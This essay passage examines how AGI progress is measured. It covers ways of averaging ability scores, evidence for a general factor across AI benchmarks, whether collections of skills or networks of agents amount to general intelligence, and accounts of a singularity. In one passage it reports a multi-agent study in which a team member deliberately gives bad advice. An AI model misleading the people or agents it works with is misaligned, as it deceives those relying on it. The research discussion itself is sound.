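In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 could solve calculus problems but couldn't remember a conversation from the day before. Measuring how close such a system is to AGI requires an aggregation rule, a formula that combines many ability scores into one overall score or verdict. The result depends heavily on the rule. An ordinary average of ten ability scores puts GPT-5 at 57% of AGI, while another common kind of average puts it at about 10% using the same scores.

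### A score out of 100

The ten scores come from *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025 with 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a "well-educated adult".

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities to decide what to test. Psychologists built this theory from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities to AI and give each a tenth of the total score. A system that scores 100% is AGI by their definition.

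| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around limited flights | 0% | 70% |
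| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 60% |
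| Speed | Press a button as soon as a signal appears | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are from 2025, and OpenAI has since released much more capable models. As of August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

GPT-5 scores zero on storing new memories. Users can partly make up for this by pasting old material into a long prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long prompts take a lot of computing power and don't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, so a system that relies on them can look more general than it is.

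Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. The weights within each ability are also a choice, and some are odd. Planning counts for 1% of the total, the same as skill with a computer mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total "could be misleading", because a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with it.

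### Averages that penalise weakness

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. An extra ten points in mathematics count as much as ten points in memory, even if the system is already excellent at mathematics and has no memory at all. Fourati instead uses a family of averages called generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

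Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities. The exponent p controls how far a strength can compensate for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores.

Two imaginary systems with only two abilities show the effect. One scores 90 and 10, and the other scores 50 on both.

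| p | Name | Scores of 90 and 10 | Scores of 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | | 40 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 | 50 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | 50 |
| Towards −∞ | Lowest score | 10 | 50 |

Instead of choosing one value of p, Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. By this integrated measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Their arithmetic means are 58% and 27%. (Fourati's 58% for GPT-5 is one point higher than the current figure in *A Definition of AGI*.)

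The 24% depends heavily on the range of p. When p is negative, GPT-5's zero for memory makes the result almost zero, so half of the range adds very little to the average. If we averaged only from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would score about 45%.

Fourati defends the lower figure, 24%, by comparing it with the best GPT-5 version's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of François Chollet's puzzle benchmark. That score is much closer to 24% than to the higher figure, 58%. But it depends on how hard the puzzles are, and an easier set could have produced a score near 58%.

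Fourati also applies the measure to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, using its published scores on 17 benchmarks. The model gets 67%, close to its ordinary average of 72%. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model can store new memories for later, so Gemini had no zero to lower its score. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was almost three times as close to AGI as GPT-5. Fourati warns that no percentage can measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

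### A jump that comes from the formula

Suppose that developers gave GPT-5 a modest long-term memory, raising that score from 0 to 30, and changed nothing else. Fourati simulates this improvement in an imaginary model labelled "GPT-6?". With the scores in *A Definition of AGI*, the arithmetic mean barely moves:

- Before: (90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57
- After: (90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 30 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 60

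The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a single zero would make the result zero. To prevent this, Fourati replaces any zero with a floor of 10^−6. The table shows how GPT-5 scores under different rules with this floor.

| Rule | Memory at 0 | Memory at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57 | 60 |
| p = 0.5 | 49 | 57 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 10 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Almost 0 | 49 |
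| Lowest score | 0 | 30 |

The same improvement in a model would move it from a tenth of the way to AGI to more than halfway if its abilities were combined with a geometric mean, but would raise its score by only three points with an arithmetic mean.

Raising the memory score from 0 to 1 takes the geometric mean from 10 to 39, but raising it from 1 to 100 only takes the mean from 39 to 61. The starting figure of 10 depends on the floor, which nobody measured. It would be 0 with no floor and 39 with a floor of one percentage point. Fourati's table lists a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, which is roughly what we get if the floor is a millionth of the full score instead of a millionth of a percentage point.

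The fourth step in the argument for a singularity is that general intelligence arrives abruptly. A graph of the geometric mean could seem to confirm this even if every ability had improved gradually, much as pass-or-fail scoring can make smooth progress on one task look like a jump.

A jump may still be real, even if it depends on the formula. An assistant that forgets everything overnight can't manage a three-month project, however good it is at mathematics, so a modest memory might suddenly make it useful for many jobs. But it could already solve a mathematics problem without a memory. Strict rules suit tasks that need every ability at once, while the arithmetic mean suits separate tasks that each need one. To find out which kind is more common in real work, researchers would have to give systems the missing ability and count how many more tasks they could complete.

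Strict rules can also produce absurd results for people, such as implying that a deaf person lacks general intelligence. A deaf person might score close to zero on auditory processing, which would lower an arithmetic mean by at most ten points. Under a geometric mean with Fourati's floor, the same person could score below 20% even with full marks for everything else.

Strict rules are also sensitive to how finely we divide the abilities. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing includes full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm, rhyme or musical judgement. When Fourati takes a geometric mean within this ability, the 60% falls almost to zero. On-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 5% because one of its five parts scores zero. A researcher could therefore get a low total by splitting abilities until a part scored zero.

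If no ability can score more than 100, all these rules give the same verdict at the definition's own threshold, because each kind of average reaches 100 only when every ability does. The choice of rule matters when someone sets a lower threshold, such as 90%, or extrapolates the total to predict when AGI will arrive.

### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind's framework avoids the problem by not calculating a total. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026, Ryan Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties that they expect a general system to need. Eight are basic:

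- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, use several of the basic faculties together. Burnell and colleagues propose to evaluate a system in three stages:

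1. Test it on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Developers shouldn't have access to the questions beforehand, and an independent organisation should check the tests and results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, report what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

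The resulting profile is easier to interpret than the scores in *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-5's 40% for visual processing is the share of available points it earned, which doesn't show how many people it would beat. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing tests of progress towards AGI, including the one in that paper, for lacking robust comparisons with people and leaving out parts of human cognition.

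So far, the framework is mostly a plan. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, because good tests for several of the faculties didn't exist. When Google DeepMind announced the framework, it also launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

A profile also doesn't remove the need for an aggregation rule. Researchers still have to combine many tasks into a score for each faculty, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how to do this. For readers who want a verdict, a natural rule would be to call a system AGI if it is above the human median on all ten faculties, as one of the hypothetical systems is. This amounts to judging a system by its lowest score, and it is stricter than it sounds. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would be above the median on all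 ten.

The choice of faculties also affects the verdict. DeepMind treats speed as something to measure separately, partly because it depends on hardware. If we dropped speed from the list in *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5's average would rise from 57% to 60%, the same increase it would get from gaining a modest memory. Commercial indexes have the same problem. The Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis averages ten benchmarks, and version 4.0 replaced three that the best models had largely mastered, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. An unchanged model's score can therefore differ between versions of the index.

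### Do abilities rise together in AI?

If abilities always rose together, almost any sensible average would rank systems in the same order, so how we combine them would matter much less. Human abilities do go together to some extent. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this overlap as a general factor, *g*. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

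To see what such a percentage means, suppose there are five tests and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The largest factor then accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 60% of the variation. If the five tests were unrelated, it would still account for 20%, because each test contributes a fifth of the variation. With ten unrelated tests, it would account for 10%. So percentages from studies with different numbers of tests aren't directly comparable.

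Researchers have repeatedly found a large general factor in AI benchmark scores:

- Ilić and Gignac, in a 2024 study that Kearns (2026) describes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 591 models. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
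- Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.
- The research group Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found about half in a more varied collection of benchmarks.

Models that rank high on a benchmark in one subject tend to rank high on benchmarks in other subjects too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.68 between rankings of the same models on two benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category.

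This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. For each benchmark, Epoch AI estimates an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. It fits the curves and the models' capabilities together, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum and no threshold for AGI.

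The index can't by itself prove that AI has one general ability, because its method assumes this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, adopts a single capability scale for simplicity. The evidence for the assumption is that the single scale predicts most benchmark scores well. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the distances between scores depend on the statistical model. Even if we trust the ranking, a ten-point gain at the top of the scale may not represent as much progress as a ten-point gain lower down.

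### General ability, or something else?

A common factor could reflect a real general ability, but it could also arise for other reasons, such as progress over time. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more lessons. Similarly, newer AI models beat older ones on almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will be correlated if the models come from different years. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large, so time explains only part of it.

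Krakauer also argues that AI models are becoming more specialised. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. These samples are very small, and Krakauer's statistical tests didn't confirm a second factor in either period.

Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between abilities is weaker. After removing the general factor, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and concluded that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But this method produces negative correlations even if there are no trade-offs. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and if some are above zero, others have to be below it. With five benchmarks, this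 gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

Model size could also explain why scores on different tasks are correlated. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between models' scores on 19 difficult language tasks. Adjusting for the number of parameters reduced it to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but not most of it. Kearns did not adjust for differences in training data or computation, which could explain more.

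Whether AI has one dominant ability or two large ones can depend on the shape of the curve that a researcher assumes scores follow. In Kearns's simplest analysis, which assumes a straight line, one factor accounts for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. Kearns's preferred model assumes an S-shaped curve and also takes account of size, and its two largest factors account for 41% and 36%. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the curve seems to be responsible for the change.

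Shared training data could also contribute to the general factor. Most language models learn from overlapping parts of the internet, so a model that absorbs this material better will improve at many subjects at once. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further. It attributes the whole general factor to training data, model design and other technical features, and denies that it has anything in common with human *g*. The paper presents this as a theorem, but the formula only lists the suspected causes. And skills learned from shared data would still be general if the model could use them on unfamiliar problems.

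The tests may also be too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the 75% factor partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. Ilić and Gignac suggested that their factor was closer to achievement (what someone has learned) than to intelligence. Krakauer reports that they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems.

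Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. A sudden, general improvement is more plausible in the deep world, because developers in the contingent world have to improve each ability separately, and there is no particular reason for the last few to arrive together.

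A small second factor in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at agents' tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the factor's name, "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI admits that this isn't strong evidence. A better test would be whether generally capable models also did better at an unusual task that no developer had trained for. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so it is hard for them to be sure that a task is unusual.

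A perfect correlation between abilities wouldn't make a system equally good at them. If three models scored 80, 90 and 100 in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 in memory, the two abilities would correlate perfectly, but all three models would still have terrible memories. If every model scored zero for memory, a factor analysis couldn't include it, because a score that never varies can't be correlated with anything. The general factor in AI therefore covers only the abilities on which models already differ. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for mathematics rose from 40% to 100%, while the scores for speed and for both kinds of long-term memory didn't change.

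## Can a collection of skills amount to general intelligence?

The third step in the argument for a singularity is that enough capabilities add up to general intelligence. The simplest version of this claim is that AGI is just a large collection of skills, so developers will have built it once the collection is big enough. Critics answer that general intelligence is the ability to do many things with a few ideas, and that adding more skills doesn't provide this ability.

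### More with less

*Large Language Models and Emergence*, by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, argues that intelligence is doing "more with less", which means explaining more and more with a few basic ideas. Adding a new method for every new problem is doing "more with more", which the paper doesn't count as intelligence. A calculator, for example, contains many efficient methods for arithmetic but can't turn any of them into a method for something else. A gifted mathematician may be poor at arithmetic but has ideas that apply to many problems.

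Their main example is the inverse-square law. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the pull to a quarter. The same rule applies to electric charges, sound and light. In each case we can picture something spreading out evenly from a point over an area that grows with the square of the distance. Someone who understands this doesn't need to learn four separate rules.

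Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell also use the word "emergent" more strictly than people who apply it to sudden jumps on benchmarks. For them, emergence requires that a much shorter description of a system, which ignores most of its details, still predicts what the system will do. Engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe without tracking a single molecule, for example. They list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold when something is emergent:

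1. **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same kind leads to a new organisation with a simpler description.
2. **Criticality:** the system reorganises rapidly, as water does when it freezes.
3. **Compression:** the system forms a condensed internal representation and makes use of it.
4. **Novel bases:** the system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks that it can combine in many ways.
5. **Generalisation:** what the system gains from one task also works on different tasks.

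A language model could have emergent capabilities in this sense without emergent intelligence. Emergent intelligence means using such condensed ideas to solve a broad range of problems, with little modification from one problem to the next.

It is hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it meets these conditions. In physics, simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure, which the three researchers call "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies and language models show "knowledge-in" emergence, absorbing structure from complex surroundings. A model that does something impressive may therefore have picked up the method from its training text, and researchers have to look inside it to find out whether it has condensed what it absorbed. For example, researchers found a representation of the board inside OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game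 Othello. But a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which is closer to a collection of rules of thumb than to a compact model.

The three researchers conclude that emergent intelligence is unproven in language models. Their standard for emergent intelligence concerns how a system works rather than what it can do. They accept that many problems may need brute force and that language models could be extraordinarily useful for those. So a system could fail their standard and still do most people's jobs, or most AI research.

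### An archipelago of experts

In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) replies that this standard would rule out most human thinking. He relies partly on experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980. Participants had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Beforehand, the participants had read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that arrived at the same time along different roads.

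In one experiment, the researchers presented the story as part of a memory test and didn't mention that it was relevant. Only 3 of the 15 participants (20%) found the solution, and perhaps only one of them noticed the analogy. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but in the next experiment, too, only 35–43% succeeded without a hint. When the researchers told people to use the story, 100% succeeded in one experiment and 76% in another, counting partial solutions.

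Experts' skills are also surprisingly narrow. Kilov cites studies in which neurologists did badly at diagnosing heart patients, and radiologists were no better than other people at finding Wally in a crowd. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices when researchers changed the rules, as did expert accountants with a new tax law. Kilov's explanation is that experts have seen so many variations that situations that look new to the rest of us are familiar to them. In a 1998 tournament that paired each player with a computer, Garry Kasparov only drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier. The computers had taken over tactical calculation, his main advantage, but the result doesn't suggest that his chess was unintelligent.

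Kilov argues that if narrow expertise counts as intelligence in people, it should count in machines too. AGI could then be an "archipelago of experts", with millions of specialised modules that share no unifying principles. One module might diagnose eye diseases and another manage supply chains.

Kilov accepts that the inverse-square law is a real case of doing more with less, but suspects that scientists who make several such discoveries may just be lucky. He compares them to 10,000 people who each toss a coin 20 times, and estimates that about ten will get at least 15 heads. The correct figure is about 207, so luck would produce even more apparent geniuses than he thinks. But the comparison shows only that luck is a possible explanation for repeated success.

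### Rare transfer and general learning

The tumour experiments show that people often fail to notice a useful analogy, but most participants could use one once they knew that the story was relevant. Another study is better evidence for Kilov. Students learned to solve one mathematical problem and then tried others with the same structure. Only 50–68% succeeded, even when the researchers told them exactly which numbers corresponded.

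Even if transfer were very rare, people could still have a general ability to learn. A neurologist who can't diagnose heart disease could presumably have trained as a cardiologist instead, and the studies of experts didn't test this. Kilov himself says that people usually cope with a new subject by accumulating knowledge of it. Being able to do that for almost any subject is a general ability, and a fixed set of modules doesn't have it, however many modules it contains.

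His appeal to consistency therefore doesn't show that a collection of skills amounts to general intelligence. If Kasparov's chess is intelligent, a machine's chess may be too. But we don't call Kasparov *generally* intelligent because of his chess, so adding more modules like it wouldn't necessarily produce general intelligence. Kilov's criticism of the demand for elegance is more convincing. If AGI only has to match people, and people mostly do more by having more to work with, AGI may do so as well.

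### Is AI-written mathematics "more with less"?

*Large Language Models and Emergence* dates from 2025, before AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. One of the 2026 results looks much like the transfer that most participants in the tumour experiments missed. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid has 180 such pairs, and some other arrangements of 100 points have more. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit of n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, which means that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Physics World reports that an OpenAI model disproved this with ideas from algebraic number theory, a subject that seems to have little to do with arranging points on a surface. Nature reports that Liam Price, who has no formal training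 in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve another of Erdős's problems with a strategy that surprised specialists.

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts most of these advances into two groups: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques. The second group involves reusing an idea on a different kind of problem, which is what Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell ask for and what a collection of calculators couldn't do.

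It is less clear that AI does this with "less". In The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests penalising models in training for exploring too many dead ends, which might make their search more like a person's. At present, the rewards depend only on the answer. He also expects models to keep improving quickly, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was not a counterexample. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's model Claude, announced that proof in four pages and published a formal version of 17 million lines, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

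The proof's 17 million lines don't measure how many ideas it needed, because a formal proof spells out steps that a mathematician would skip. A better measure would be the length of the shortest version that a specialist could follow. So far, people seem to be doing much of the work of simplifying these proofs. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs, and Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, mentions complaints that OpenAI's proofs provide no insight. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston as saying that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding". For anyone who agrees, a proof that provides no insight has a serious shortcoming. But the shortcoming is in explaining results, and the models had already used ideas from one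 subject in another to get them.

### Do separately learned skills combine?

Most real tasks need several skills, and developers can't train a model on every combination. With 100 basic skills and tasks of five steps, there are 100^5, or ten billion, possible tasks. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) uses this exponential growth to argue that a general system has to learn basic skills and then how to combine them.

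Learning skills separately is often not enough for a model to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small language model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another copy on sequences of operations. For example, counting positions from 0, a sequence might start with [1, 2, 3], insert a 4 at position 2, delete the number at position 0, and insert a 5 at position 1, to get [2, 5, 4, 3]. The first copy got better at single operations but barely improved at sequences, while the second generally improved at both. The first copy struggled most with tasks that required merging results from several branches. It could do nearly all the individual steps, but its accuracy on the whole task soon fell almost to zero as the task got longer.

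*OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. After training on two skills separately, models often scored over 69% on each, but in almost every case they failed at problems that needed both.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more successful in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Their model could already transform a string of text in various ways. Reinforcement learning taught it to apply one transformation to the result of another, including in combinations that weren't in its training data. It could then chain more than two transformations, and the ability carried over to a different task for which it already had the basic skills. Training it to predict the next word of the same data had none of these effects.

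*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. In its experiments, reinforcement learning made models better at combining skills only if their earlier training had included some combined problems. The studies found that practice at combining skills helps, but their results differ on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do it from scratch.

Two skills can interfere with each other even when a model has mastered both. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers left a language model's parameters unchanged and trained small blocks of extra input, each of which taught it one operation. One block made the model move the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another made it swap neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. When the researchers used two blocks together, average accuracy did not exceed 7.6% on any model they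 tested. When they instead ran the model twice, using the first result as the second input, accuracy was 88–100%.

The blocks weren't interchangeable either. On one model, blocks trained alongside particular partners reached a median accuracy of 98.0% as pairs. When the researchers replaced those partners with blocks that had learned the same operations separately, the pairs' accuracy fell to 12.7%, even though each replacement scored at least 90% alone. The tasks were artificial and the models small, and real agents mostly store their skills as text or code, so these numbers wouldn't apply to them directly. But the results show that skills that each score well alone won't necessarily work together.

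Larger systems can avoid much of this interference by giving each skill its own run, as the two-run test did. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied a harness that keeps a long document outside the model's prompt. The main model writes a program that cuts the document into short pieces and sends them to other runs of the model. After training on short tasks, this system did almost as well on many tasks that were 2 to 64 times longer, while the model without the harness did much worse. The main model could also reuse a strategy in a different subject. Training it to find texts with a similar writing style, for example, helped it find similar mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues explain that each run saw only a familiar kind of problem, even though the task as a whole was new.

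### General ability from many systems

The skills could also be spread across many AI systems. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis that general ability will first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. They compare this to a research institute, which can solve problems that no single member could. For instance, an agent writing a financial report might ask a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combine the results.

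One reason to expect this is that most tasks don't need the most capable model, so customers will often prefer a cheaper specialist. Shared standards for communication also make it easier for agents to find and hire each other. Tomašev and colleagues think that general ability could build up gradually as agents join the network, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better "orchestrator", the agent that divides up the work. The second possibility is relevant to the fourth step in the argument for a singularity, because it would be a sharp transition without an improvement in any individual skill. It might also be hard to notice, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks in enough different fields that none of their members can solve alone.

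*Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical argument for networks of specialists. A single model has to compromise between tasks that pull its parameters in different directions. It also has to learn from data with many dimensions (features that can vary independently), and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With D dimensions and an acceptable error of ε, it needs roughly (1/ε)^D examples. If a router instead sends each problem to one of K specialists, each of which deals with only d dimensions, the specialists need roughly (K/ε)^d examples.

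With an error of 0.1 and ten dimensions, the single model needs 10^10 examples. Five specialists with three dimensions each need (5/0.1)^3 = 125,000, ignoring constant factors.

Most of this advantage comes from the assumptions. The calculation assumes that the problem is divided perfectly among the specialists, but doesn't allow the single model to discover any structure. A large enough model might also avoid the compromise by storing separate solutions to different tasks. And each specialist would have to relearn whatever its task has in common with the others. Liao and colleagues consider routing mistakes and conclude that error falls as specialists are added but eventually rises again. In their formula, though, both parts of the error grow with the number of specialists unless each new one makes the remaining problems simpler, so whether adding specialists reduces error depends on how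 well the work divides.

Experiments support this last point. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and total computation. The largest gain was on financial analysis, where a team with a central coordinator performed 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

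### Selection, transfer and new skills

A collection of skills needs some way to choose between them, and current AI systems can choose badly even when the right choice is obvious. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four language models discussed questions for four rounds and then voted. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower than their best member. With the largest gap, a team whose best member scored 80% would score about 47%.

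Telling the teams which member was the expert helped only a little. Human teams usually defer to a known expert, but the models compromised between the expert's answer and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. Because they compromised, a member that deliberately gave bad advice did little damage. The experiments used models up to the GPT-5 generation, and an orchestrator with the authority to overrule the others might well do better. But it would need to judge who is right about almost any subject, which is itself a rather general ability. A patchwork may therefore move part of the problem of building AGI into the orchestrator without solving it.

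The second requirement is transfer, because a system that can choose only from its existing skills will be stuck when none of them fits. The AI-written mathematics and Zhang and colleagues' harness both show some transfer, so a lack of it is no longer a good reason to dismiss current systems as mere collections of skills. But neither shows that AI can transfer ideas reliably in ordinary work, where problems rarely come with a clear statement or a way to check the answer.

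The last requirement is learning new skills without losing old ones. *When Skills Fail to Compose* reports that when a block was retrained on eight examples to work with a partner, its median accuracy on its original task fell to between 0.9% and 23%. Practising the original task at the same time kept that accuracy at 89–99%, but took twice as many examples. People can often learn a simple task in minutes from spoken instructions, which Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell regard as a mark of real understanding. A language model can also follow new instructions immediately, but unless something stores what it has learned, it has to start again in the next conversation.

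A network of agents could get around this by adding a new specialist whenever it lacked a skill. But if human developers notice the gap, collect the data and train the specialist, the general ability to learn belongs to the developers and the network together. If the network can do all this itself, it has the ability that Kilov's archipelago lacks, and if it needs little data, it would also do well by Chollet's definition of intelligence. To find out, researchers could give a network a job that none of its agents can do and record how much human help it needs to learn the job.

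## Why would AGI set off runaway growth?

The fifth step in the argument is that once AI reaches the human level in every field, whether as a single model or as a network of specialists, it would improve AI at an ever-increasing rate. Without this acceleration, human-level AI would not be a singularity. Whether it happens depends mostly on how quickly AI research gets harder as it advances, and on how much more research AI could do without more chips.

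### Three meanings of "singularity"

I. J. Good described the *intelligence explosion* in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The philosopher David Chalmers quotes this line at the start of *The Singularity* (2010), one of the best-known defences of the idea.

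Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay made the word "singularity" popular, mainly argues that once minds much greater than ours make the important decisions, we can't foresee what they will do, just as nobody outside a black hole can see past its edge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, relies instead on a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that technology, like evolution before it, has always advanced at an increasing rate, and he extends that trend into the future.

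One of these ideas can be true without the others. An intelligence explosion could be predictable if we knew where it would stop. A single superintelligent machine could be unpredictable even if it never built another and no explosion followed. Kurzweil's curve was rising long before there were computers, so it doesn't depend on AI that improves AI.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) concludes that accounts of a singularity share three elements, which are acceleration, discontinuity (a break in human history) and superintelligence (minds far beyond ours). Authors disagree about what accelerates. For Good it is intelligence, for Kurzweil the number of computations per second that a dollar buys, and for the economist Robin Hanson economic growth. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because he sees no reason to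 rank this step above earlier leaps in complexity on a cosmic scale. Eden's three elements help to identify what a forecast leaves out. For example, a chart of ever-cheaper computing shows only acceleration, and someone still has to explain why cheap computing would produce superintelligence.

Good's loop makes machines smarter, but in 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed one that only makes them faster. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI takes over the research. After two years the AI runs twice as fast, so it does the next two years' worth of thinking in one year, the next in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit within four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4. The argument's weak point is its assumption that research consists entirely of thinking, since a chip factory takes just as long to build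 however fast its designers think.

### Chalmers's premises

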